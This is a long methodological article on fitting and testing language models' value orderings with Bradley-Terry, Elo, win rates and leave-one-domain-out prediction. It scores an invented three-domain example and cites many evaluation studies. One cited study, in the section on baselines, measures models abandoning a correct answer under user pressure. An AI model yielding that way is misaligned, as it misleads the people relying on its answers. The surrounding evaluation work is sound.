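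A value's utility becomes infinite when the model chooses it in every scenario, which is most likely when a domain has few scenarios or they all set the same value against a trivial drawback. It is less of a problem if the model gives the same answer every time it sees a particular scenario. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 12 models to recommend one of two options in 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. But its recommendations favored different values in different dilemmas, so the utilities remained finite without a penalty. Firth's correction, a form of shrinkage designed for small samples and unanimous outcomes, barely changed the results.

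### Options that serve several values

Chandak and colleagues code whether each option promotes (1), violates (−1) or is neutral towards (0) each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They subtract the second option's codes from the first's. In one dilemma, holding a psychiatric patient against his will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If discharging him does the opposite on all four, the differences are 2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice. The log-odds of choosing the first option are the sum of each value's difference multiplied by its weight.

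Regression is better than treating each choice as several separate contests between values. When a model reports the overstated drug results in Chiu and colleagues' dilemma, the contest method records one win for truthfulness over collaboration and another over the protection of sick children. One decision becomes two comparisons, and protection takes a full loss even if the model was really rejecting collaboration. A regression keeps the decision in one row and uses other scenarios to estimate each value's contribution. This works only if the values vary separately. If care and protection always appear on the same side, the researcher can estimate only their combined weight.

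The sum-to-zero rule no longer works when options serve different numbers of values. In the invented medical domain, an honest answer beats a caring one 65% of the time. Suppose the honest answer also serves autonomy. The difference in utility between the two answers becomes 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.4, and the honest answer wins only 40% of the time. It would be strange for an option to become less attractive because it serves another value. Autonomy's utility of −1.0 only means that it is weaker than the other two values, not that the model dislikes it. If we add 1.5 to all three utilities, every one-against-one prediction stays the same, but the honest answer that also serves autonomy now wins 75% of the time. When the data include such options, the researcher should therefore drop the sum-to-zero rule and estimate the overall level of the utilities from the choices.

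Published summaries of these weights can make a moderate preference look overwhelming. Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 1, and GPT-5.2 has a share of 0.676 for beneficence and 0.061 for autonomy. Undoing the conversion gives a difference in weights of only 0.63. With that difference, the fitted model chooses beneficence about 65% of the time when one option promotes beneficence, the other promotes autonomy and nothing else is at stake.

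The value labels can matter more than the details of the fit. Eight physicians relabelled the 50 dilemmas without seeing the original labels, and pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. When Chandak and colleagues refitted the same decisions with the new labels, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only 2. A researcher who finds a different ordering in one domain should repeat the fit with independent labels before concluding that the model's priorities differ there.

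### Bradley-Terry, Thurstone, Elo and win rates

For moderate preferences, the Thurstone model's normal curve gives nearly the same predictions as the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry. If honesty beats care 65% of the time and care beats autonomy 77% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that honesty will beat autonomy 86% of the time, and Thurstone predicts 87%. The predictions differ more when preferences are strong. If both rates are 95%, Bradley-Terry predicts that autonomy will beat honesty in about 28 of 10,000 choices, while Thurstone predicts 5. The choice of model therefore matters mainly for log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

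Chawla and colleagues change the curve in another way, by assuming that the model answers at random with probability α:

P(a over b) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

If a model answers at random 20% of the time (α = 0.2), even a value with an enormous utility wins at most 90% of the time. Fitting a separate α for each domain could keep random answers in family scenarios from looking like weaker priorities. But three values give only three pairwise win rates per domain, and estimating two utility gaps and α uses all three, leaving no data to check the fit.

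Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In Chiu and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, truthfulness is rated 1,090 and care 986. This 104-point difference equals a utility gap of 0.60, which gives a 65% chance of choosing truthfulness over care.

The ratings are updated after each choice rather than fitted to all the choices at once. A value's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the choices. Suppose honesty and care start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each beats the other twice. If honesty's two wins come first, care finishes 11 points ahead, and the reverse order puts honesty 11 points ahead.

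In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) shuffled the same 1,000 simulated results into different orders. The ratings were unstable when the two sides were nearly equal, especially with a large K, but became steady when averaged over at least 100 orders. Elo gives later results more weight, which is reasonable for chess players because recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but a fixed model does not change between choices. If a researcher processes the invented example one domain at a time with K at 32, care will usually rank first when the family scenarios come last, and honesty will when the work scenarios do.

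A value's raw win rate is the share of its conflicts that it wins, so the rate depends on the value's opponents. Suppose the medical data contain 100 conflicts between honesty and care, 400 between care and autonomy, and none between honesty and autonomy. Honesty wins 65% of its conflicts. Care wins 69% because most of its conflicts are with autonomy, the weakest value, so it ranks first even though it usually loses to honesty. Bradley-Terry corrects for this by accounting for opponents' strength. In a crossed design with equal numbers of conflicts for every pair, win rates and Bradley-Terry give the same ranking, though win rates alone don't provide a probability for each pair.

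Discarding answers can upset this balance. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked which of two values matters more. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The paper excluded these answers before computing win rates, so two values could end up with different sets of opponents even if the questions had paired them equally.

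| Method | What it provides | Main weakness | Use in the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A probability for every pair | Infinite utilities without shrinkage | Best default |
| Thurstone | A probability for every pair | The same | Good check on strong preferences |
| Elo | Ratings that convert to probabilities | Later choices count more | Only after averaging over many orders |
| Win rates | A ranking | Depend on the opponents | Quick check in a balanced design |

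Changing the fitting method does not help when the choices fit no single ordering. If a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as either, under Bradley-Terry or any other model that gives every option independent noise from the same distribution. Chawla and colleagues tested this condition on seven language models and four tasks, and rejected it for nearly every combination. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, a cycle that no set of utilities can reproduce.

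The invented example passes the same test when its domains are pooled. Honesty beats care 62% of the time, care beats autonomy 64% of the time, and honesty beats autonomy 74% of the time, which is higher than either of the other two rates. A single ordering fits these pooled choices almost perfectly, even though the family domain has a different ordering.

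## Predicting choices in a domain left out of the fit

To test whether the ordering from medicine and work also holds in the family, a researcher has to fit it without the family choices and then use it to predict them. Leave-one-domain-out prediction does this for each domain in turn. Machine-learning researchers use the same method to study domain generalization, or how well a system trained on some kinds of data works on a new kind.

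### The procedure

1. Set one domain aside completely, including every paraphrase of its scenarios, both option orders and all repeated answers.
2. Choose the strength of shrinkage using only the remaining domains.
3. At that strength, fit the value utilities and the position and wording terms to all the remaining domains.
4. Use the fit to calculate the probability of each choice in the domain left out.
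5. Score these probabilities once against the choices the model made.
6. Put the domain back, leave out the next one, and repeat until every domain has had its turn.
7. Average the domain scores with equal weight.

Step 5 allows only one scoring of the held-out domain because a researcher who sees the score, changes the fit and scores it again has used that domain to choose the fit. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Validity*, followed this rule in a study of how AI agents select software tools. For each of 49 domains, they did all their training and tuning on the other 48 and tested once on the domain left out. They gave every domain equal weight in the average.

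Weighting domains equally stops the largest one from deciding the result. Chetvergov and colleagues gave equal weight to four datasets of 104 to 3,000 situations, so the smallest counts for a quarter of the average, compared with 2% if they had weighted by number of situations. In a crossed design the domains start at equal size, but refusals can still shrink one of them.

An average can also hide very poor predictions in one domain. According to *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023), the usual practice is to report the result for every domain as well as the average.

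### The scores in the three-domain example

In the invented example, we can average each value's utilities from the two training domains instead of fitting utilities to individual answers. If we leave out the family domain, honesty gets (0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.0, care gets (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2, and autonomy gets (−1.0 − 0.6)/2 = −0.8.

The gap between honesty and care is 1.2, so the forecast is that the model will choose honesty in 76.9% of these conflicts. When it does choose honesty, the log loss is −ln 0.769 = 0.263. When it chooses care, the log loss is −ln 0.231 = 1.463. In the family domain it really chooses honesty only 35.4% of the time, so the expected log loss is

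0.354 × 0.263 + 0.646 × 1.463 = 1.038

The other two conflicts work the same way.

| Family conflict | Forecast gap | Forecast | True rate | Loss if first value chosen | Loss if second value chosen | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 1.2 | 76.9% | 35.4% | 0.263 | 1.463 | 1.038 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 1.8 | 85.8% | 50.0% | 0.153 | 1.953 | 1.053 |
| Care over autonomy | 0.6 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.437 | 1.037 | 0.650 |

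The mean of the last column is 0.914. Both conflicts involving honesty have a high loss because honesty is much weaker in the family than in medicine or at work. The forecast for care over autonomy is exactly right but still has a loss of 0.650, because we can't be certain of a single choice even when we know its correct probability.

The next table repeats the calculation for all three domains. It lists the training utilities in the order honesty, care, autonomy. The last column shows the result of halving these utilities before predicting.

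| Domain left out | Training utilities | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Rank correlation | Log loss, utilities halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.5, −0.1, −0.4 | 76% | 0.581 | 0.196 | 1.0 | 0.624 |
| Work | 0.3, 0.3, −0.6 | 62% | 0.651 | 0.229 | 0.5 | 0.656 |
| Family | 1.0, −0.2, −0.8 | 50% | 0.914 | 0.336 | 0.0 | 0.759 |
| Mean | | 63% | 0.715 | 0.254 | 0.5 | 0.680 |

Halving the utilities keeps the ranking but moves every forecast closer to 50%. The forecast for honesty over care in the family falls from 76.9% to 64.6%, which is still wrong but less confident. Log loss rises slightly in medicine and at work but falls much more in the family. The mean falls from 0.715, which is worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip, to 0.680, which is better. Some of the original loss therefore came from overconfidence, and a researcher who reported only 0.715 might conclude that the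 ordering had no predictive value outside the domains used to fit it.

### What each score misses

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the model picks the value that the forecast favours, with half credit when the forecast is exactly 50%. It's the easiest score to explain, but it ignores how confident the forecast is, so halving the utilities changes no accuracy figure in the table. In the family domain, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even though the forecast probabilities are far worse than guessing 50% every time.

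*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports a training run in which measuring only accuracy would have missed a large rise in the error of the model's probabilities. The outcome that the model rated most likely was the right one 95.4% of the time before training and 94.9% after, but the squared error of its probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.109.

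Log loss takes confidence into account, but a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong has a loss of 6.9, ten times that of a 50% forecast, so a single mislabelled scenario can matter a lot.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model chose the value and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Because the worst possible score is 1, the Brier score is less sensitive than log loss to mislabelled scenarios, but it barely distinguishes strong overconfidence from extreme overconfidence. If the model makes the other choice, forecasts of 99% and 99.99% have Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, while their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2.

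Rank correlation compares the order of the training utilities with the order of utilities fitted to the held-out domain. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed. It ignores the size of the gaps between utilities, so it suits the weakest version of the claim, that a model ranks values in the same order in every domain. It is crude when there are few values. With three values and no ties, Spearman's version can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

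Predictions can have a good rank correlation with the true values and still be numerically poor. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) predicted how experts would rate practice counselling conversations on a five-point scale. They had three sets of conversations, on tick bites, vaccination and school matters, and left out each in turn. The average rank correlation was 0.53. But the predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.44, compared with 0.99 for the experts' ratings, and the researchers advise against reporting the predictions as scores on the scale without recalibration. They also calculated the correlation within each set before averaging, because pooling the sets would have rewarded a method for predicting which set has higher ratings overall. Pooling value conflicts across domains would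 cause the same problem, since one domain may have wider gaps than another.

All of these scores can also improve because a forecast captures the model's preference for an option's position, which is unrelated to its values. If a model picks the first option 70% of the time, always predicting the first option is 70% accurate. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in waiting time and opening hours, then predicted choices on new pairs. Predictions that used waiting time and opening hours were better than predictions from option order alone in only two of six combinations of model and assigned role. A researcher testing a value ordering should therefore average the forecast and the model's choices over both option orders of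 each scenario, and score the averages as well as the single answers.

Log loss is the best main score for a global ordering, because the claim is about probabilities and the fitted model produces them. Accuracy is also worth reporting for readers who want to know how often the predicted value is correct.

### Tuning the shrinkage

Shrinkage can change the result as much as the choice of score. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to tune a method when one domain is held out: testing it on unused data from the training domains, leaving out each training domain in turn, or testing it on the held-out domain itself.

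The table shows what each does in the invented example when the family domain is left out. For simplicity, the researcher tunes a single multiplier for the training utilities. A multiplier of 1 means no shrinkage, and 0 means a forecast of 50% for every conflict.

| Data used for tuning | Best multiplier | Log loss in the family |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios from medicine and work | 0.96 | 0.90 |
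| Work predicted from medicine, and medicine from work | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| The family scenarios | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row has the best score but is not a valid test, because the researcher needed the family choices to learn that the ordering should be ignored in that domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such results oracle results and ask researchers to label them. Tuning on the test domain can raise scores a lot. One standard test uses handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites their finding that most of the reported gains on it vanish when researchers tune without the test domain.

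Tuning on new scenarios from medicine and work hardly shrinks the utilities, because the average of the two domains fits both of them well. Leaving out each training domain in turn is better in principle because it is closer to the real task of predicting a new domain, but it needs more than three domains. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids this method partly because it leaves too little training data when there are few domains.

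The invented example has the same problem. When medicine is left out, the researcher tunes on work and family, which predict each other so badly that the best multiplier is 0. When work is left out, the best multiplier is 0.11. With the multipliers chosen for the three domains, the mean log loss is 0.727, slightly worse than the 0.715 without shrinkage. Hallmen and André also had only two training sets for each choice. In one version of their system, the selection for one of the three sets added two components, and using that selection would have lowered the average correlation from 0.523 to 0.495.

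With only three domains, it is safer to fix the amount of shrinkage before looking at any held-out score. A researcher who decided in advance to halve the utilities could report the 0.680 from the example. But trying ten multipliers and keeping the one with the best held-out score would tune the multiplier on the held-out domains, even if each fit excluded the domain it was tested on.

### Four ways to split the data

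Researchers often report that a value ranking predicts held-out choices. How much this supports a global ordering depends on what they held out. The last column below gives the expected log loss in the invented example, assuming the researcher has plenty of answers and doesn't shrink the utilities.

| Held out | Still in the fit | A good score supports | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | Other answers to the same scenarios | Predicting repeat answers | 0.631 |
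| Scenarios | Other scenarios from the same domains | Predicting new scenarios of a familiar kind | 0.631 |
| Value pairs | Both values, each in conflict with other values | Placing the values on one scale | 0.631 |
| Domains | The same value pairs in other domains | Predicting a new subject | 0.715 |

The first three splits all fail to reveal the problem in the family domain. Each keeps some family choices in the fit, and the test data have the same mix of domains as the training data, so the ordering does well just by predicting the pooled rates, in which honesty beats care 62% of the time.

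In real data the first split usually gives better scores than the second. Suppose a researcher has only one medical scenario that sets honesty against care and asks it ten times. If the model chooses care every time, nine of the answers predict the tenth perfectly but give little information about the next medical scenario. A researcher can prevent this by keeping all answers to a scenario on the same side of the split. In a separate test of whether a model's internal activity reveals its choices, Chetvergov and colleagues assigned 3,111 situations to training, 992 to tuning and 1,041 to the final test.

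Holding out value pairs tests the ordering more strictly. For example, the researcher fits choices between honesty and care and between care and autonomy, then adds the two fitted gaps to predict choices between honesty and autonomy. Chawla and colleagues did this with pairs of items such as jokes or people in a car accident. They divided the pairs into five groups and held out all comparisons of a pair together. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest on the accident dilemmas and on a factual task about radioactive half-lives.

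This test is also useful within a single domain. If one ordering can't predict held-out pairs in medicine, its poor predictions for the family domain may have little to do with that domain.

### A random split with 3,302 values

Tim's validation, posted on LessWrong, used a random split. He fitted his ranking of 3,302 values to a random 90% of the 43,960 questions and predicted which value would win in the other 10%. He repeated this 50 times for each language model. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. It was 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63.9% for GPT-4o.

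These results are well above chance, so the rankings contain information about the models' choices. Where accuracy is low, the model may have no stable ordering, or it may have a stable one with small gaps between values. If it chooses honesty over care 60% of the time in every domain, even the best possible forecast of that choice is right only 60% of the time. Comparing log loss on the same splits with the loss expected if the fitted probabilities were right would help separate the two explanations.

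The high figures do not show that the rankings hold across domains. Each value appears in 27 questions on average, and a random split leaves about 24 of them in the fit. Questions about medicine, work and family end up in both the fitted and held-out sets. Grok-4 could rank honesty above care in medicine and below it in the family, and a single fitted ranking would still predict most of the held-out answers if one of those domains were much more common.

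Tim also checked whether the rankings predict behaviour in longer conversations. He used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI talks with the model being tested and a grader scores the transcript. He tested four models whose rankings had predicted held-out questions well, using 20 pairs of values and four conversations per pair. The check cost about $150.

In all four models, the value with the higher utility also tended to score higher in the conversations. This is encouraging, since a ranking from single questions could easily have failed in a conversation. The result was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the gaps between its tested values were smaller. The sample is also small, and Tim chose pairs for which the rankings predicted strong preferences, which are the easiest to get right. The check changed the format of the interaction but didn't hold out any domain.

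In a second, less successful check, Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values a model ranked highly. Across all models, this did not reduce refusals. He suggests that training may instil something like fixed rules that override other values.

### High accuracy within each domain

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving animals, saving people of different nationalities, and political policies. They fitted separate utilities for each model and domain, after setting aside 5% of the pairs in that domain (459 to 701 pairs). They didn't predict choices from one domain to another.

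The utilities predicted the held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the 28 results ranged from 88.9% to 100%. Some of these choices were probably easy to predict. Average accuracy was highest for religion, at 98.6%, where the outcomes differ in the number of people saved as well as in their religion. Every model's three highest-ranked outcomes in that domain each saved 1,000 people, and its three lowest-ranked each saved one.

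Even a perfect score here would not measure transfer, because the utilities for animals were not used to predict choices about policies. A model's choices could depend mostly on numbers in one area and on fairness in another, and each separate fit would still be excellent.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities affect how well a model works. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Text written for a preferred outcome beat text for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct instruction to try hard improved quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect better work. A model can have stable priorities between values without working harder for a reward, so this isn't evidence against a global ordering.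 It does show that high held-out accuracy is weak evidence about behaviour outside the kind of choice used to measure it.

### Values that occur only in the held-out domain

If loyalty occurred only in family scenarios, leaving out the family domain would remove it from the fit. Without shrinkage, its utility could not be estimated. With ridge shrinkage, the software would report a utility of zero, set entirely by the penalty. The model would then forecast that honesty, with a utility of 1.0, beats loyalty 73% of the time, and that loyalty beats care, with a utility of −0.2, 55% of the time. These forecasts look ordinary even though they rest on no data about loyalty.

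The researcher should score only scenarios whose two values both occur in the training domains, and report what share of the held-out domain this covers. A good score on 95% of family scenarios means much more than a good score on 40%. The researcher can also merge rare values into broader ones, for example by counting loyalty as a form of care, but only before seeing the choices. Otherwise they could pick whichever merger predicts best.

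This problem would make it hard to repeat the LessWrong study with domains. A value such as "dramatic craft" probably occurs almost only in questions about fiction. If a researcher left those questions out of the fit, most of the values in them might have no utility, and the test would cover only the general values that fiction shares with other subjects.

### Shared templates

Information can also leak between domains when their scenarios have a common source. The usual version of one handwritten-digit dataset has the same 1,000 digits in every domain, rotated by a different angle in each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this reuse a leak of test data, so they gave each domain its own digits.

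If the researcher writes a version of each seed, such as the one about hurt pride, for every domain, the training data will contain a near-copy of each test item from the held-out domain. To test whether the ordering also holds for new conflicts, the researcher can divide the seeds into five groups, fit the model on four of them in medicine and work, and score its predictions on the fifth in the family domain. Repeating this for each group takes five fits per held-out domain, each with a fifth less data.

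Three utilities are too few to encode individual scenarios, so the leak may be small. But Hallmen and André found a large effect in one of their comparisons within a single set of conversations. The same actor played the parent in several of the vaccination conversations. When the researchers kept each actor's conversations on one side of the split, their main system's correlation fell from 0.380 to 0.205.

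Separating the seeds doesn't help if the same phrases occur in every domain. If the caring option always offers to "gently reassure" someone, a model that tends to choose options containing this phrase will seem to rank care highly in all three domains. The prediction for the family domain will then succeed because the preference for the phrase carries over. A researcher can check for this by writing the scenarios from several templates, using each template in every domain, and leaving one template out of the fit along with the domain.

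## Baselines and ceilings for judging the prediction

In the invented example, the transferred ordering (fitted on the other domains) has a mean log loss of 0.715, or 0.680 with its utilities halved. A loss of 0.680 would be excellent for a model that is almost indifferent between its values, but poor for one with strong priorities. To interpret a loss like this, a researcher needs simple predictors that the ordering should beat and better-informed ones that show how much lower the loss could go.

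### Coin flips and option order

A coin flip gives each option a probability of 50% and has a log loss of 0.693 in every domain. An ordering with a lower loss has some predictive value, though the model's values may not be the reason.

The position-only model predicts each choice from the order of the options alone. The researcher fits its position term on the training domains and scores it on the held-out domain. *PerSo* (2026) randomised the order of two options and found that 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. For those models, a position-only forecast would lower the log loss by at most 0.013. The other three picked the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. At 65.5%, the position-only loss is 0.644, well below the 0.680 in the example.

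The researcher needs to check position effects for each model separately. *CCD-Bench* (2025) reports negligible position bias across 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, but it pooled the choices of 17 models, whose biases could partly cancel out. Models may also prefer the letter A to the letter B, and *GYROval* (2026) distinguishes this from a preference for the first position. If A always comes first, a single term covers both preferences. If the researcher averages forecasts and choices over both option orders, the position-only forecast is 50% for every scenario, the same as a coin flip.

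### Shuffled value labels

To check whether the value labels matter, the researcher randomly shuffles the fitted utilities among the values, so that care might get honesty's utility. The forecasts stay equally confident, so any change in the score comes from the labels.

The labels of three values can be assigned in six ways, including the correct one. In the example, the mean log loss is 0.796 across all six assignments and 0.715 for the correct one. The ordering therefore contains information about the held-out domains, even though its overconfidence makes its loss higher than a coin flip's. The exception is the family domain, where the loss is 0.914 for the correct assignment and 0.885 on average across all six. The ordering from medicine and work therefore predicts this domain worse than a random ordering does on average.

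With three values, the correct assignment would rank first by chance one time in six. Five values give 120 possible assignments, so the chance falls to one in 120 and the check is much more convincing.

*Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a related measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit synthetic datasets. With three values, a utility model has two utility gaps to fit three pairwise rates, so it can come close to many invented sets of rates. A good fit within one domain is therefore weak evidence that the language model has an ordering there.

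### A predictor that reads the text

A researcher can also train a predictor on the scenario text without the value labels. It learns from the model's choices in the training domains and then predicts the choices in the held-out domain. A simple version might use only word counts, option length and whether an option requires action. If this version predicts as well as the value ordering, the model's apparent priorities may come from a preference for certain phrases or for inaction.

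Hallmen and André included simple baselines of this kind when they predicted experts' ratings of counselling conversations. Basic transcript statistics, such as the number of questions, and numerical summaries of sentence meaning had rank correlations of 0.06 or less in held-out sets. Scores from language models that rated skills such as paraphrasing reached 0.523. The simple features therefore can't explain the successful predictions.

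The result is harder to interpret when the text predictor is a strong language model. It can recognise honesty and care without labels, so it may predict better by using the same values more accurately. Better predictions would show that the labels leave out something useful, but not that values are irrelevant.

### The average ordering of other models

A model may share its value ordering with most other language models. To test this, the researcher fits utilities to other models' choices in the same training domains, averages them, and uses the average to predict this model's choices in the held-out domain. If the average predicts as well as the model's own ordering, the prediction is still useful, but it isn't evidence of priorities particular to this model.

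Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a similar baseline to test whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. A model's description of its own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did, compared with a correlation of 0.53 for the average measured behaviour of the other models. They left other versions of the same model, with reasoning switched on or off, out of this average because a near-copy would make the baseline unfairly strong.

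They also estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation with the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 44%. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates ranged from about 4% for which subjects are difficult for a model to about 97% for some tests of whether AI agents follow policies. The estimate depends on which other models are in the comparison, so they use it to rank evaluations, not as an exact measurement.

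Models may be especially similar in the values they favour. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models 3,000 situations from Reddit and counted how often each model chose each of ten values. These value profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while correlations between human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But two models with the same profile can choose differently in individual situations.

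Models can differ on a single important conflict between values. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) found that all eight models tested had security and universalism (concern for all people and nature) among their top three values, but four put security first and four put universalism first. An average ordering would predict most of their choices well, but it couldn't show which of these two values a particular model prefers.

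Suppose the average utilities of other models in the invented example are 0.6 for honesty, 0 for care and −0.6 for autonomy. These averages predict the model's choices with a mean log loss of 0.632, much better than the model's own transferred ordering does. But the comparison is unfair if the other models' fits included family scenarios, because the transferred ordering was fitted without them.

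### When one answer dominates a domain

Suppose a fourth domain, school, contains 100 conflicts between honesty and care, and the model chooses honesty in 90 of them. Always predicting honesty would be 90% accurate, and so would any ordering that puts honesty above care, however wide the gap between them. An accuracy of 90% therefore shows only that the ordering ranks this one pair correctly.

Log loss gives more information than accuracy. Suppose the model chooses honesty in 90 of 100 cases and caring in the other 10. If the transferred ordering gives honesty a 70% probability in every case, its log loss is 0.441, compared with 0.325 for a constant forecast of 90%. The researcher can also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on the honest choices and the accuracy on the caring ones. Always predicting honesty gets all of the honest choices right and none of the caring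 ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the results should include a trivial predictor. The study asked language models multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages. All the models did better than chance, but none beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The best model, GPT-4o, was 36.7% accurate.

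In a crossed design, a suitable trivial predictor favours one value and treats the others as equal. If the full ordering can't beat "honesty first, everything else tied", the test supports a general preference for honesty but not a ranking of care and autonomy. The researcher should choose the favoured value from the training domains, because choosing it from the held-out domain would leak test data into the baseline.

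### The own-domain fit

The own-domain fit estimates utilities from some of the held-out domain's scenarios and predicts the model's choices in the rest. It shows how well an ordering estimated from the domain itself can predict choices there. A common method is to divide the scenarios into five groups and predict each group from the other four.

Scoring the fit on the same scenarios used to estimate it would set the ceiling too high. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* that comparing a transferred model with a fit scored on its own training data "stacks the deck" against the transferred model. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) likewise uses held-out data to estimate both a fitted model's error and the lowest achievable error.

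The two fits should also have the same amount of training data. With 60 scenarios per domain, the own-domain fit uses 48 at a time, while the transferred fit uses all 120 from the other two domains. To match them, the researcher draws 48 scenarios at random from the other two domains, fits the ordering and scores it, then repeats this many times and averages the scores. The result from all 120 scenarios is also worth reporting, because a real forecast would use all the available data.

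Even with matched sizes, the own-domain fit can lose when a domain has few scenarios. With k values and n independent answers, its expected log loss is above that of the true utilities by roughly

(k − 1) / (2n)

With 48 answers, the excess is about 0.02 for three values and about 0.16 for 16 values. The approximation is poor for very small samples, and repeated answers to one scenario count for less than independent ones. In medicine, the transferred ordering's loss is 0.048 above that of the true utilities. An own-domain fit based on fewer than about 21 independent answers would therefore usually predict medicine worse than utilities borrowed from work and family, because the noise in its estimates would add more loss than the errors in the borrowed utilities.

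In the counselling study, where each set had only 53 to 85 conversations, Hallmen and André's main system did better when trained on the other two sets (average rank correlation 0.533) than when trained within the held-out set (0.420). With matched training sizes, the transferred version still reached 0.506. When the researchers scored both versions on identical subsets of conversations, the transferred version, trained on its full data, led by 0.065 and was ahead in 19 of 20 random splits.

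A simpler system in the same study used only the language models' scores. On identical subsets, its transferred version led its own-domain version by just 0.006. A system with fewer inputs is easier to fit to a small dataset, which may explain why the gap was so small. If the transferred ordering predicts better than the own-domain ordering in a test of values, the most likely reason is that the own-domain fit had too little data. That result would not show that the model's family choices follow its medical priorities better than its family priorities.

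The own-domain fit also assumes that one ordering works within the domain, but Chawla and colleagues found cycles in models' choices that no single ordering can produce. The researcher can check this assumption by predicting each pair from its own rate in the domain, without fitting utilities. If the rates predict clearly better than the fitted utilities, part of the prediction error arises within the domain and would remain even with perfect transfer.

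A neural network could also serve as a reference. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) uses one to estimate how predictable people's choices are in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Unlike the simpler value-based models, the network could give a girl a different value depending on which side of the road she was on. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), adding a few features to a simple model closed much of the gap between it and the network.

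A ceiling set by a flexible model can make transfer look worse than it is. Andrews and colleagues predicted how people from 44 groups valued lotteries. Flexible machine-learning methods were slightly better than economic models within most groups, but less reliable when predicting a new group. The transferred and own-domain fits should therefore use the same kind of model. Otherwise the difference in their accuracy reflects both the transfer and the use of a simpler model.

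### The limit set by repeated prompts

If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, no predictor can be right every time. To measure this limit, the researcher asks the model about each scenario several times and compares the answers.

Suppose the model chooses honesty in a proportion q of its answers to one scenario. Two of its answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the best possible forecast is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If q is 0.9, the answers agree 82% of the time, but always predicting honesty is right 90% of the time. The agreement rate can therefore be somewhat lower than the highest possible accuracy. For q = 0.9, the lowest possible log loss is 0.325. With few repeats, the researcher should estimate q from some answers and score that estimate on the others.

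Lee repeated a sample of scenarios after three to four weeks, at a temperature of zero, and the eight models gave the same answer 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. For the least consistent model, the highest accuracy a prediction could reach on these scenarios is between 91.7% and 95.7%, depending on how the model's inconsistency is spread across them.

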